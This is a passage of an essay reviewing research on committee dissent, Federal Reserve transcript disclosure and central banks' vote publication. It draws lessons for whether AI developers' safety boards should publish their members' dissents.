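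Disagreement may also produce more views than a group can use. In *Group-level integrative complexity*, Brodbeck, Kugler and colleagues tested groups of four students under four conditions, with twelve groups in each. Dissent helped groups tell different perspectives apart, but it was recapping the discussion step by step that helped them combine those perspectives. A safety board whose members argue well might still need someone to pause the discussion regularly and summarize it.

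The pilot experiment required each group to agree on one candidate, so a published tally would have been 3–0 every time, both for groups that had argued their way to the answer and for groups that had never looked for it. The useful disagreement was voiced during discussion and had ended before any votes could have been counted.

### Appointing someone to disagree

If disagreement is useful but people are reluctant to voice it, a board could assign someone to disagree. The Catholic Church did this in 1587, when it appointed a devil's advocate to argue against candidates for sainthood. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has long doubted that such role-playing works, and she describes her two experiments on it in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018).

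In the earlier experiment, people sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should get. Everyone favoured a low sum. The messages they read were scripted, and in some groups one of the supposed colleagues argued for a high sum, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were identical in both cases. Afterwards, people who had faced a sincere dissenter listed thoughts on both sides of the case, while those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for their original view.

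*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion nobody knew, one known to disagree with what she was arguing, and one known to believe it. An accomplice typed the same comments in every case. After eight rounds on a management problem, participants listed as many solutions as they could. Only those who had faced the sincere dissenter came up with more solutions and more creative ones. Being asked to argue the case was enough to remove the benefit, even when participants knew the advocate believed it. Nemeth suggests that role-players don't show the courage of real dissenters, and that people don't engage in the same way with someone they can't hope to persuade.

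Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite two reviews which found that assigned dissent does improve group decisions, but they add that the structure such techniques impose on a meeting might explain the improvement. Nemeth measured the thoughts and solutions that individuals listed after a scripted exchange, not whether groups made correct decisions. A devil's advocate may well be better than no dissenter, but a developer would be mistaken to treat one as a replacement for a member who actually thinks the model is dangerous.

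Publishing dissents makes it harder to decide whether to appoint a critic. The role protects the critic because a chief executive who reads her objections can't tell whether she meant them. Outsiders couldn't tell either, so they would learn little from her published objections about how divided the board was.

### Committees that set interest rates

Two teams of economists compared groups with individuals in simulated monetary policy. Blinder and Morgan (2000), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One?*, began with a simpler task. Princeton students watched balls drawn from a computerised urn that started half red and half blue and at some point changed to 70% of one colour. They had to say which colour had become more common, and they lost points for answering before the change or long after it. Playing alone, students named the right colour 84.3% of the time. When the same students discussed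 the task in groups of five around one computer, they were right 89.3% of the time and needed no more draws to decide.

If five people judged independently and each was right 84.3% of the time, their majority would be right 97% of the time. The students fell well short of that. One likely reason is that an unlucky run of draws misled all five at once, as a flawed report could mislead a whole safety board.

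In the second task, students managed a small model of the economy for 20 quarters by changing the interest rate. They had to notice and respond to a hidden shock that arrived early. Groups scored 88.3 out of 100 on average and individuals 85.3. The first change in the rate went the wrong way in 15.7% of individual games and 9.5% of group games.

Half of the group games required a majority and half required unanimity, but the rule made almost no difference in either task. Blinder and Morgan noticed that once three or four students agreed, the rest "fell in line immediately", even when the rules didn't require it. The students mostly didn't know one another, had a few dollars at stake and had no outside audience, yet they still produced near-unanimous votes. A 5–0 vote on a safety board could arise in the same innocent way, and it would be just as uninformative. In a follow-up, *Leadership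 in Groups*, groups with designated leaders did no better than groups without them.

*Committees Versus Individuals* (Lombardelli, Proudman and Talbot, 2005) describes an experiment at the London School of Economics in which 170 students, in 34 committees of five, also set interest rates in a simulated economy. They played alone first, then as a committee, then alone again. Committees scored 68 on average and individuals 41. Part of that gap is due to practice, since the students were still learning in the early rounds. Their average of 51 when they played alone at the end is a fairer comparison, and it is still well below the committees' score.

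The experiment was unusually close to a formal ballot. Each member entered a rate on a separate computer, the program adopted the middle one, and everyone then saw all five votes without names. Some of the improvement came from taking the middle vote, which protected the committee from its worst players. Lombardelli and colleagues attribute the rest to members learning from one another's votes. Committees that could also talk scored 67, compared with 69 for those that couldn't, so the students seem to have learned as much from the anonymous votes as from conversation.

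The experimenters used separate computers because, in trials, when a committee gathered around one machine, its decisions leaned towards the view of whoever was entering the votes. Any safety board whose chair writes up the group's conclusion could face a similar bias. To reduce it, the board can collect written votes simultaneously, show everyone the spread, and discuss it before deciding, all without publishing anything.

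### Useful dissent and published dissent

Even if dissent improves decisions, the experiments on it don't show that boards should publish their dissents. The students choosing a pilot argued in a closed room, and the researchers promised to use the video only for research. Nemeth's sincere dissenter was an accomplice who followed a script and did not risk upsetting an employer. In both cases the experimenters supplied the disagreement. On a real board, a member with doubts has to decide whether to speak, and the prospect of publication could make them more or less likely to do so.

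The Zurich experiment comes closest to connecting the two questions, because the voters sometimes held balls of different colours. In some committees, a well-informed voter held a red ball and a poorly informed one held a blue ball. These committees always chose correctly when the observer saw only the decision. They were wrong 22.6% of the time when the observer also saw the votes, and 44.8% of the time when the observer saw the discussion too. The voters made worse use of the same disagreement when the observer saw more than the decision.

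A company that wants the benefits of disagreement can therefore get them in private, by choosing members who see things differently and recording their opinions before they confer. The argument for publishing needs other support, perhaps that members prepare better when others will see their work, or that outsiders can hold the company to account. Like most of the formal models, the Zurich game simply gave members their information, so it couldn't have detected better preparation. It also tested named votes and live chat, which differ greatly from a dissenting member's written reasons.

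### Students with little at stake

The participants in all the interest-rate experiments were students, which may matter. Before the London sessions, Lombardelli and colleagues had tried the game on staff at the Bank of England, and they report that the finding about discussion contrasted with those trials. People who know a subject may have more to tell each other than students who have just been introduced to a model. In that case, expert members of a safety board would lose more than the students did if publication made them guarded.

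The stakes were small as well. Participants in Zurich earned about 57 Swiss francs for two hours. In the fully open sessions, poorly informed voters who deferred to a supposedly well-informed partner lost only 0.65 francs on average by doing so, which may be why so many more deferred than the theory predicted. A member of OpenAI's advisory group who admits she lacks the knowledge to judge an issue, or changes her mind on the record, could be risking reappointment. If higher stakes make people more guarded, the conformity effect would be larger on real boards than in the laboratory.

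It is harder to say how the short life of these groups affects the comparison with real boards. Fehrler and Hughes reshuffled their committees every round so that voters couldn't build favours or grudges. Colleagues who have worked together for a year know who understands biology and who doesn't, so a bluff like those in the Zurich chats would rarely succeed. But they also have to keep working together after a published disagreement.

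The jar, urn and pilot tasks each had a right answer, and in the Zurich experiment the observer learned it before judging anyone. A voter who stubbornly backed the wrong colour was penalised within minutes. A safety board that holds a model back may never learn whether it was right, and outsiders would then have to judge its members by how sure and united they seem. Visser and Swank's model predicts that members in that position will hide their disagreements, but none of these experiments tested that situation.

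## The Federal Reserve before and after its transcripts became public

In 1993 the Federal Reserve officials who set US interest rates learned that the public would be able to read what they had said in their private meetings. Unlike the students in the laboratory, they had careers and reputations to protect. A nearly complete record survives of how they talked before and after, and it is probably the best evidence on what happens when a committee's private discussion becomes public.

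The seven Federal Reserve governors, who are based in Washington, and the presidents of the twelve regional Reserve Banks take part in meetings of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC). All nineteen speak, but only twelve vote. The governors and the president of the New York bank always have a vote, and the other eleven presidents share four votes in rotation.

Today the Fed's post-meeting statement names any dissenters and gives the policy each would have preferred. The minutes, published about three weeks later, add the dissenters' reasons but otherwise summarise the discussion without attributing arguments to individuals. Only the transcript, which the Fed holds back for about five years, shows who said what. In 1993 the Fed already published votes with names, but some weeks after the meeting.

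### October 1993

Fed staff had taped the meetings since the mid-1970s to help them write the minutes. Members knew about the tapes but thought the staff erased them afterwards. The staff did record over the tapes, but only after typing out almost every word, and they kept a copy of the transcript.

The typescripts came to light because of Henry Gonzalez, a congressman angry about the Fed's secrecy and leaks to the markets. Most members learned of them on a conference call on 15 October 1993, while preparing for a hearing of the House Banking Committee. Alan Greenspan, the Fed's chairman, was evasive with the committee at first. He opposed releasing any verbatim record, warning that the result would be "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Under pressure, the Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay. It formally extended the policy to future meetings only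 in February 1995, but members already expected this. Researchers therefore treat November 1993 as the first meeting at which everyone expected the public to read their words.

Economists call this a natural experiment. Congress forced the change, so its timing didn't depend on how well the committee's discussions were going. The people recorded in the earlier transcripts also believed that no outsider would ever read them. Four members had heard about the typescripts before October, but excluding those four doesn't weaken the main results.

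### More objections than dissents

Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, went through the transcripts for 1989 to 1997 and noted whether each speaker agreed with the interest rate that Greenspan proposed. Members with a vote disagreed aloud 11.8% of the time, but only 7.5% of official votes were dissents. (The article originally gave 28% for the first figure. Meade corrected it after two other economists pointed out the error.)

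Even the corrected comparison understates the gap. The official vote covered both the interest rate and the "bias", a signal of which way the committee might move next. Voters objected aloud to Greenspan's proposed bias 19.1% of the time, or about 122 times, but cast only about 55 dissenting votes on the rate and bias together. If a safety board behaved like this, someone who read only its votes would miss more than half of the objections.

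Meade suggests several reasons why members who disagree may not dissent. They may dissent only when they disagree strongly, or fear that too many dissents would weaken the Fed as an institution. They may feel they owe the chairman support because he has to defend the decision in Congress. They may also have given up on changing this decision and be speaking up to influence the next one.

Members without a vote were more outspoken about the interest rate and disagreed 19.3% of the time. This may be because every non-voter is a regional president, and presidents disagree with the chair more than governors do. We therefore can't conclude from the difference that people talk more freely when they don't have to follow up with a public vote.

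### Fewer challenges to the chairman

Meade and Stasavage, in *The Dangers of Increased Transparency in Monetary Policymaking* (2008), found that members challenged Greenspan less once they expected the public to read the transcripts, even after allowing for the state of the economy and the Fed's own inflation forecasts. An earlier version of the study, *Publicity of debate and the incentive to dissent* (2004), reports that disagreement fell over both the interest rate and the policy bias, meaning the committee's leaning on future rate changes.

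The votes provided a useful check because members had always known that the Fed would publish them. The release of transcripts should therefore not have changed how members voted, and it didn't. Members also became less likely to object to a proposal and then vote for it. They dissented in votes about as often as before, so this change must have come from objecting less in discussion rather than from greater honesty. Anyone who followed only the published votes would not have known that members were raising fewer objections.

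In *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026) estimate the size of the change using meetings from 1970 to 2008. Before November 1993, governors disagreed with the chair 29% of the time. Afterwards, the rate was about ten percentage points lower, other things being equal. Disagreement among Reserve Bank presidents fell by much less.

Before-and-after comparisons like these can't rule out other causes. The economy of the mid-1990s was fairly calm, and members may simply have had less to argue about. Researchers can adjust for growth, inflation and unemployment, but not for everything that makes decisions easier in one year than in another.

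### Measuring a conversation

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, tried to get around this problem. They also looked for the discipline effect, which earlier studies of the transcripts had mostly ignored. Their main comparison covers the four years on either side of the change and the 19 members who were serving when it happened.

They analysed two parts of each meeting separately. In the first, members describe the state of the economy, usually from notes prepared over several weeks. In the second, they discuss what to do about interest rates. Greenspan opened this part with his own view, so members had to respond to him and to each other with less preparation. If publication makes members work harder, the effect should be clearest in the first part, whereas any increase in conformity should show in the second.

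Some of the measures are simple counts of words, statements, questions and numbers. To measure content, Hansen and colleagues used a topic model, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, without being given a list of subjects. It produced 40 groups, many of them easy to recognise, such as inflation, trade and commodity prices. The model then estimated how much of each member's speech belonged to each group, which shows whether a member was discussing the same topics as everyone else or raising different ones.

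To measure disagreement, they took Meade's record of who had objected to Greenspan's proposals and found the topics that best predicted an objection. They could then use any member's remarks to estimate how likely that member was to be dissenting, even if the member never said "I disagree".

After November 1993, the policy discussion became longer but less conversational. Members spoke 30% more words but made 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions. Hansen and colleagues don't rely on these averages, partly because the Fed began lightly editing the transcripts after 1993, and removing short interruptions makes any meeting look more scripted.

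They instead compared how newer and more experienced members changed. Outsiders already have a firm opinion of someone who has spent thirty years at the Fed, but they know much less about a newcomer, who therefore has more to gain or lose from a transcript. The economy and the editing affect everyone at a meeting, so if newcomers change more than veterans, concern for reputation is a better explanation. Some newcomers were already famous economists, but the method compares each member with his or her own usual behaviour, which largely answers that objection.

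The last column below shows how much more a newcomer changed than a colleague with 20 more years at the Fed, as a percentage of the average before 1993.

| Part of the meeting | Measure | Change for the whole committee | Extra change for newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Numbers quoted | +53% | +48% |
| Economy | Share of speech about data | No clear change | +24% |
| Policy | Numbers quoted | +45% | +78% |
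| Policy | Statements made | −16% | −34% |
| Policy | Questions asked | −29% | −52% |
| Policy | Estimated chance of not dissenting | No clear change | +3.5% |

Both effects appear. In the discussion of the economy, newcomers brought more data and covered subjects that their colleagues hadn't, as they would if they were preparing harder. In the policy discussion, they asked fewer questions, kept to a narrower range of subjects and became a little less likely to dissent.

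Hansen and colleagues then repeated the analysis as if the change had come in October 1990, when nothing relevant happened. They found almost no statistically significant effects, which is reassuring. But the estimated effect on newcomers' use of numbers in the economic discussion was 47.5%, nearly the same as the estimate for the real date. They attribute this to noise, which may be right, but it also makes the real estimate somewhat suspect. The other signs of better preparation are more credible, because the false date produced effects in the opposite direction for the share of speech about data and for numbers in the policy discussion.

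The finding on dissent is also somewhat fragile. It loses statistical significance when the program sorts words into 70 groups instead of 40, although the size of the effect hardly changes. The drop in questions doesn't depend on how the program groups words. It may also matter more to a safety board, because a new member who stops asking how the testers reached their conclusion does harm even if she never intended to vote against them.

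### Which effect was larger

Members' contributions should become more informative with more preparation and less informative with more conformity. To see which effect was larger, Hansen and colleagues measured each member's influence by how much the subjects she talked about turned up later in her colleagues' remarks, giving more weight to colleagues who were influential themselves.

Newcomers gained influence relative to veterans. Their influence on the committee's next policy discussion rose by 0.8% to 5.5%, depending on the measure of overlap between speakers, and their influence on Greenspan rose by 1.6% to 12.4%. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the discipline effect was at least as strong as the conformity effect.

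This measure is weak evidence of influence, because colleagues may take up a newcomer's subject to dismiss it, and the committee may spend more time on a subject than it deserves. Still, if publication had only made newcomers timid, they probably wouldn't have become more influential.

The result for Greenspan is particularly relevant to AI developers. Hansen and colleagues compare the FOMC of those years to an advisory committee with a single decision-maker, since members could argue but could rarely, if ever, pass a policy Greenspan didn't want. The FOMC was therefore more like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group than its formal voting rules suggest.

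### How both studies can be right

Most of the two studies' findings are compatible, though they seem to support opposite advice. Meade and Stasavage measured whether people contradicted the chairman, which is where conformity does harm, but they had no measure of preparation. Hansen and colleagues also found some conformity, along with a benefit that counting objections could not have detected. The same newcomer could come to a meeting with better evidence about the economy and then object less when the discussion turned to interest rates.

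Meade and Stasavage found that dissent fell after 1993, but the text-based measure showed no decline for the committee as a whole. When Hansen and colleagues applied their own comparison to Meade and Stasavage's hand-coded record, dissent seemed to fall more among newcomers than among veterans, but the difference could have been chance. Publication probably reduced open disagreement on the committee, though nobody has established by how much.

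Hansen and colleagues suggest keeping the free discussion in a meeting private and publishing the part that follows, in which members read out prepared positions. They point to the Bank of England, which adopted such a rule in 2015. A safety board could similarly hold a private discussion, after which each member would write an assessment for the company to publish.

Fed members changed how they talked even though nobody outside would read their words for five years. A developer that released its deliberation records after five years might therefore make its safety board more guarded straight away, while regulators got the records too late to use them. A shorter delay might have stronger effects, but the Fed has never tried one for transcripts.

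### Did the decisions get better?

Hansen and colleagues say that their results don't imply that US monetary policy improved after 1993. The American economy did well in the late 1990s for many reasons unrelated to transcripts. Meade and Stasavage suggest that publication may have allowed Greenspan's views to dominate, and mention critics who believed that interest rates had been too low for too long before the financial crisis. Neither the boom nor the crisis shows what the committee would have decided if its discussions had stayed private.

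Iaryczower and colleagues try to answer this with a model of how members form and express their views. They estimate how often each member recommended the right policy, and how often the same member would have done so under the other disclosure rule. They find that publishing transcripts makes members more accurate in recessions, less accurate in booms, and more accurate overall.

The gain comes from members hiding their biases, not from harder work, which the model leaves out. Some members lean towards higher interest rates and others towards lower ones, whatever the evidence. When outsiders can see their recommendations, both kinds move towards the middle to look like impartial experts. On a safety board, a head of product who usually wants to release and a researcher who usually wants to wait might restrain themselves in the same way.

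But members may also have an audience that likes their bias. Once their words were going to be public, regional presidents responded more strongly to unemployment in their own districts, which in the model makes their recommendations less accurate. Stasavage's theory of public debate predicts that representatives who want to look loyal will behave this way. Publication could make a head of product more impartial or more partisan, depending on whether she cares more about what outside experts or her own department think.

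Iaryczower and colleagues measure accuracy by inferring which policy was right from economic forecasts and the pattern of members' recommendations, assuming that some members are experts who always know the right policy. They don't check recommendations against what later happened to prices and jobs. Their result is a good reason to doubt that conformity must make decisions worse, but it isn't evidence that publishing the transcripts lowered inflation or unemployment.

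### Votes that were public all along

The 1993 change provides much less evidence about the effects of publishing votes, because the Fed published them both before and after, leaving researchers no period of secret voting to compare. The gap Meade found between objections and dissents might exist because the votes were public, but it might equally come from loyalty to the chairman, which members could feel just as strongly in a secret ballot.

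The long record of dissents shows that the amount of disagreement can vary widely even when votes are published. Thornton and Wheelock (2014) report in *Making sense of dissents* that dissents were rare in the twenty years after the FOMC took its modern form in 1936. They became more common from the late 1950s and rose sharply in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when inflation and unemployment were both unusually high. At other times the number of dissents had no relation to either. The number of split votes is therefore not a simple gauge of economic trouble, and outsiders should be equally careful about reading danger into a run of split votes on a safety board.

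Governors almost stopped dissenting after the transcripts became public. Thornton (2021), in *The Fed Suffers From Too Much Groupthink*, says that he and Wheelock found only two dissents by governors after 1995, in a record that runs to 2013. It is unclear whether the transcripts were responsible. Iaryczower and colleagues found that governors went quiet more than presidents did, but Meade and Stasavage found no effect on votes up to 1997. Greenspan's private talks with governors may also explain the change. Laurence Meyer, a governor at the time, recalled that Greenspan visited each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. Governors could raise doubts during these visits, which were not transcribed.

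### The split votes of 2025 and 2026

Dissent has since returned. In January 2026, MUFG's *New Era of Fed FOMC Dissent Expected* forecast a lasting rise from the very low dissent rates of the previous thirty years. The size of the rise would depend on the next chair and on how political monetary policy became.

In December 2025 the Federal Open Market Committee voted 9–3 to cut interest rates by a quarter of a percentage point. One dissenter, the governor Stephen Miran, wanted a cut twice as large, while the other two, the regional presidents Austan Goolsbee and Jeffrey Schmid, wanted no cut. Someone who knew only the tally would probably assume, wrongly, that all three shared an objection. A safety board that approved a release with strict safeguards could divide in the same way, with one member who thought the safeguards excessive and two who opposed any release.

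Publishing the names of dissenters also helped the public judge their votes. Miran was on leave from his post as a White House economic adviser, and President Trump wanted lower rates. His vote may have reflected his honest view of the economy, but nobody can tell from the vote alone. People who knew about his other job could decide how much weight to give his dissent. They would want the same kind of information about a safety board member whose department's budget depended on a release.

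On 28 October 2026, six days before the midterm elections, the committee voted 10–2 to keep rates at 3.75% to 4%, as Gioino (2026) reported in *Fed holds rates steady days before the midterms*. Governor Lisa Cook and regional president Beth Hammack dissented because they wanted a quarter-point rise. A second article is headlined *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented* (Gioino, 2026). This can only be true of dissents on the same side, since a governor, Miran, and a regional president, Schmid, both dissented in October 2025, in opposite directions.

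Trump was trying to fire Cook when she cast that vote, as Irwin (2026) noted in *Fed leaves rates steady as governor Lisa Cook dissents*. She opposed the committee's majority and voted for the opposite of what the president wanted. Governors have long terms partly so that they can do this. This is only one case, and an official whom the president already wants to remove may feel she has little to lose. Even so, a developer that copied the Fed's named votes without giving its board members anything like a governor's job security would be copying only part of the Fed's arrangement.

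The Fed's new chairman, Kevin Warsh, is cutting the number of meetings and adding strategy sessions at which the committee will make no policy decisions, according to Central Banking's *Fed holds rates as Warsh cuts number of meetings* (2026). If the committee decides on rates less often, it will publish fewer votes, and outsiders will have fewer chances to see who disagrees. The strategy sessions could still improve discussion, because members may find it easier to question an assumption when they aren't about to vote on the chairman's proposal. That could depend largely on whether they expect their questions to appear in a transcript five years later.

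## The Bank of England and other central banks that differ on publishing votes

In 2014 the Bank of England asked Kevin Warsh, who later became the Fed's chairman, which parts of its rate-setting meetings the public should be able to read. The Bank's Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) had published every member's vote since it first met in June 1997, but no transcripts. Some other central banks publish less. The European Central Bank keeps its votes secret, and the Reserve Bank of Australia gives a count without names. Comparing the three banks shows what outsiders learn from a split vote, and how much of that depends on knowing who voted which way.

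### One member, one vote

Five of the MPC's nine members are senior officials of the Bank, including the Governor, who chairs it. The Chancellor of the Exchequer, the UK's finance minister, appoints the other four from outside the Bank for three-year terms, renewable once. *Preferences or private assessments on a monetary policy committee?* (Hansen, McMahon and Velasco Rivera, 2014) describes how the committee votes. The Governor ends each meeting by proposing the interest rate he expects most members to support. Each member then agrees or dissents, and dissenters state the rate they would have preferred.

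Between half and two-thirds of the Monetary Policy Committee's meetings up to 2014 ended in a split vote, depending on the years covered and the way of counting. In *Transparency and the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee* (2014), Warsh notes that colleagues had outvoted the Governor nine times since 1997, while neither Alan Greenspan nor Ben Bernanke ever voted in the minority as chairman of the Fed. The Governor, unlike OpenAI's chief executive, has to accept a majority that disagrees with him.

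MPC members answer for their votes individually, in speeches, interviews and hearings before Parliament's Treasury Committee. In the 2015 Bank of England speech *Independence and responsibility*, an external member quoted the Treasury Committee's view that for the MPC to be considered independent, "its members must be seen to be independent too". Named votes make that possible, but they also draw attention to a lack of dissent. According to Mondo Visione's text of the speech, long runs of unanimous votes had led some economists in the City of London to ask what the MPC was for, and even the Treasury Committee had asked the Governor why so few members dissented. The speaker replied that there is no right amount of dissent. Still, members could be tempted to manufacture disagreement if their audience expects it, which is the opposite of the conformity effect. Whether or not it deserved it,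 a safety board that reported twenty 5–0 votes in a row might meet the same suspicion.

The *Bank of England Act 1998* requires the minutes to record how each member voted. It gives the Bank six weeks to publish them, but the Bank now does so much sooner.

| Starting with | What changed |
|---|---|
| June 1997 | Minutes and named votes about five weeks after each meeting |
| June 1998 | Dissenters' preferred interest rates, where earlier records gave only "higher" or "lower" |
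| October 1998 | Minutes and votes 13 days after the decision |
| March 2015 | Transcripts of the part of the meeting where members decide, after eight years |
| August 2015 | Minutes and votes at the same time as the decision |
| November 2025 | A signed paragraph from each member |

### Warsh's private first day

Like the Fed before 1993, the Bank taped its meetings to help staff write the minutes, and then deleted the tapes. After the Bank confirmed this to Parliament in March 2014, its Governor, Mark Carney, commissioned Warsh's review.

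Warsh listened to recordings of the MPC's two-day meetings and noticed that members behaved differently on each day. On the first day, they tested competing explanations of the economic data and readily dropped ideas that didn't hold up. On the second, each member argued for a particular interest rate, sometimes choosing data that suited the argument. Warsh wanted the Bank to stop recording the first day because he feared a "chilling effect" if members expected outsiders to read their half-formed ideas. He thought the Bank could safely publish transcripts of the second day after five to ten years, because members had mostly finished deliberating before that day began.

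To make up for the missing transcripts, Warsh asked for fuller minutes of the first day, covering the competing explanations and how much weight members gave them. He also wanted the Bank to release the staff's briefing papers, but only when it released the second day's transcripts, because staff might otherwise soften their advice. A safety board could also publish the test reports it receives after a delay, and staff might check a report more carefully if they knew that outsiders would eventually read it.

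Warsh also wanted to delay publishing transcripts so that members could change their minds. If transcripts appeared during a run of rate increases, he argued, members might cling to views they had already expressed. A safety board member who had publicly backed a release could likewise find it hard to call for the model's withdrawal a month later. Published votes create the same pressure, but Warsh wanted the Bank to publish those sooner. Under the two-week delay then in force, members had to be vague about their own views in speeches.

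The Bank of England (2014) accepted Warsh's recommendations and chose to publish transcripts after eight years, so the first were due in March 2023, as The Independent reported. It went further on minutes than Warsh, who had asked it to publish only a short statement and the votes on the day of the decision.

Warsh's case for a private first day is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Outsiders can't check his impression of recordings that the Bank routinely deleted. The London School of Economics reports that he used research by its professor Cheryl Schonhardt-Bailey to argue against publishing the whole discussion. But the passage he quotes from her study of the Fed concludes only that publishing transcripts "quite possibly contributed", along with other causes, to a change in how members deliberated.

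### The committees Warsh would have left closed

Warsh advised against extending the MPC's new rules to two other bodies at the Bank, both of which resemble a safety board more than the MPC does. The board of the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervised individual banks and insurers using their confidential data, and it tried to reach consensus instead of counting votes. Publishing a debate about a weak bank could have made that bank's troubles worse. The Financial Policy Committee looked for unlikely events that could do severe damage to the financial system. If its members did their job well, Warsh pointed out, their greatest fears would probably never come true, so later events could not show that they had been right.

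AI developers could use each of these arguments against publishing dissents. But Warsh assumed that others would hold the PRA to account, since its chief executive regularly answered questions in Parliament and it published a detailed annual report. A safety board inside a private company doesn't face regular questioning of this kind. Warsh also objected mainly to publishing transcripts and briefing papers, which reveal far more than a tally or an edited dissent would. For the Financial Policy Committee, he suggested reconsidering the question after three to five years.

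### Nine signed explanations

On 6 November 2025 the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee announced that it had voted 5–4 to keep its interest rate at 4%. The minority wanted 3.75%. For the first time, each member explained their vote in a signed paragraph, a change that followed Ben Bernanke's review of the Bank's forecasting and communication.

The Bank of England's minutes, *Bank Rate maintained at 4%* (2025), show that the members held more than two positions. Four of the five who voted for no change worried that high inflation would persist. The fifth, Governor Andrew Bailey, thought the risks had become more balanced but wanted to see more evidence. Of the four who voted for a cut, two thought the Bank was already holding the economy back far too much, while the other two favoured a gradual reduction.

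In *MNI BOE Review* (2025), the financial analyst Tim Davis used the paragraphs to work out what might change the result. He concluded that Bailey was the only member who hadn't found the decision clear-cut, and expected him to support a cut soon if the economic data matched the Bank's forecasts and the government's budget helped lower inflation.

Davis could do this because Bailey had written down what he was waiting for. A safety board member could likewise write that she supports release now but would want the model withdrawn if outside testers broke its safeguards within a month. Readers would then know what news should change the decision.

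### Do minority votes predict the next decision?

Economists have used voting records to test whether a minority knows something that outsiders don't. They calculate the skew, which is the average of the interest rates that members voted for minus the rate the committee adopted. In November 2025, four of nine members voted for a rate a quarter of a percentage point lower, so the skew was -0.11 points. If dissent is informative, a cut should be more likely at the next meeting after a negative skew.

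Petra Gerlach-Kristen applied this test to the MPC's votes from 1997 to 2002. In *Is the MPC's Voting Record Informative about Future UK Monetary Policy?* (2004), she found that the skew helped predict later rate changes, even after she allowed for what financial markets already expected. Market expectations also seemed to adjust to the votes, which suggests traders learned from them.

Horváth, Šmídková and Zápal (2012), in *Central Banks' Voting Records and Future Policy*, repeated the test for five countries with data up to about 2009. They estimated the chance that each central bank would raise, cut or hold rates from the skew, the previous rate change and the difference between one-year and three-month market interest rates, which reflects what traders expect. The skew added information in all five countries. In Poland, for example, it raised a standard measure of how well the predictions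 fit from 0.23 to 0.33.

As a simpler check, they also looked at meetings where at least a quarter of the members dissented but the rate stayed the same, and asked how often the rate moved in the direction the minority wanted at the next meeting.

| Country | How the public learned the votes | Split votes | Rate then moved the minority's way |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | With names, in the minutes | 59% | 54% |
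| Sweden | With names, in the minutes | 19% | 80% |
| Hungary | With names, in the minutes | 70% | 67% |
| Czech Republic | Mostly as a count without names | 46% | 71% |
| Poland | Six to twelve weeks after the meeting | 46% | 64% |

The British figure of 54% is a good deal better than the result of always predicting a move in a particular direction at the next meeting. The MPC then met twelve times a year and, according to the Bank of England, changed its rate fewer than four times a year on average before the financial crisis, so that prediction would have been right less than a third of the time.

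Swedish dissents were the rarest and most accurate, perhaps because members dissented only when they felt sure. But five countries are too few to establish a pattern, and although Hungary's board split most often, its minorities still did better than Britain's.

The Czech result is the most relevant to a publication rule because the votes were informative even when the central bank withheld members' names. Horváth and colleagues therefore suggest publishing at least the vote count where naming members might expose them to outside pressure. Publishing names can still reveal a possible conflict of interest, as it did with Stephen Miran at the Fed.

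El-Shagi and Jung (2015), in *Has the publication of minutes helped markets to predict the monetary policy*, used British data from 1998 to 2014 and found that the minutes improved traders' expectations about the next decision. But traders didn't use the minutes to revise their expectations for three months ahead or more.

### Judgment or temperament

Outsiders learn more from a dissent based on a member's reading of the evidence than from one based on a fixed leaning. When a member who always wants higher rates votes for them again, they learn little. Hansen and colleagues tried to separate the two influences using data from 142 meetings of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee between June 1997 and March 2009.

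In their model, each member combines public information, including colleagues' stated opinions, with a private assessment of the economy. Members vote for the higher of two interest rates if the evidence of inflationary pressure passes a personal threshold. A "hawk", who worries more about setting the rate too low than too high, has a low threshold. A member whose private assessments are reliable relies less on the public information.

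Both things mattered. When the state of the economy was most uncertain, private assessments made a member up to 40 percentage points more likely to reach the correct decision. "Correct" here means the decision that suits an underlying state of the economy that nobody observes directly, so the 40-point estimate depends on the model fairly describing how members vote.

Preferences and beliefs are also hard to tell apart. A member whose theory of the economy tends to predict inflation will look like a hawk, even if she dislikes inflation no more than her colleagues do. On a safety board, a researcher who expects models to deceive their testers and one who is merely cautious might cast identical votes for years, and outsiders would need their written reasons to see the difference.

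Hansen and colleagues then simulated committees of different sizes. In the most uncertain periods, a committee of five Bank officials was 7 to 11 percentage points more likely to be correct than a single official, but adding four more members raised the likelihood by only another 1 to 3 points.

### What the predictions leave unproved

None of these studies shows that publishing votes led to a better interest rate. This is clearest in Poland, where the votes helped to predict what the board did at its next meeting even though they came out too late for anyone outside to use them before then. The disagreement would have been just as informative about the board's next decision if the votes had stayed secret.

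Predicting a committee's next move is also different from being right about the economy. A minority's votes will predict the committee's later moves equally well whether the minority was the first to notice a mistake or the first to make one that its colleagues later copied. As with the Fed's votes, the MPC's history can't settle the matter, because it includes no period of secret voting for comparison.

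Horváth and colleagues also infer from Poland that members put the same effort into forming their views whether their votes are published quickly or slowly. That goes beyond the evidence, because they didn't measure effort and Polish members knew the public would see their votes within three months.

A simulation in an earlier version of the paper by Horváth and colleagues shows that votes are informative only if the evidence about the right interest rate is hard to read and members vote independently enough. The evidence about AI models easily meets the first condition, but a safety board would fail the second if its members agreed on a common position before voting.

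Predictability is useful to a central bank in itself, because people borrow and invest according to where they expect interest rates to go. An AI developer's customers might also want warning that the company could soon tighten a model's safeguards. The warning would help them plan, but it wouldn't make the decision to release the model any safer.

### Why the European Central Bank keeps votes secret

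The European Central Bank (ECB) sets interest rates for all the countries that use the euro, and the heads of their national central banks sit on its Governing Council. Since January 2015, the ECB has published an account of each monetary policy meeting, but not the votes. El-Shagi and Jung recall a 1999 dispute in which the economist Willem Buiter wanted the ECB to publish minutes and another economist, Otmar Issing, opposed it. Issing thought revealing the full range of views might confuse the public and harm members' independence.

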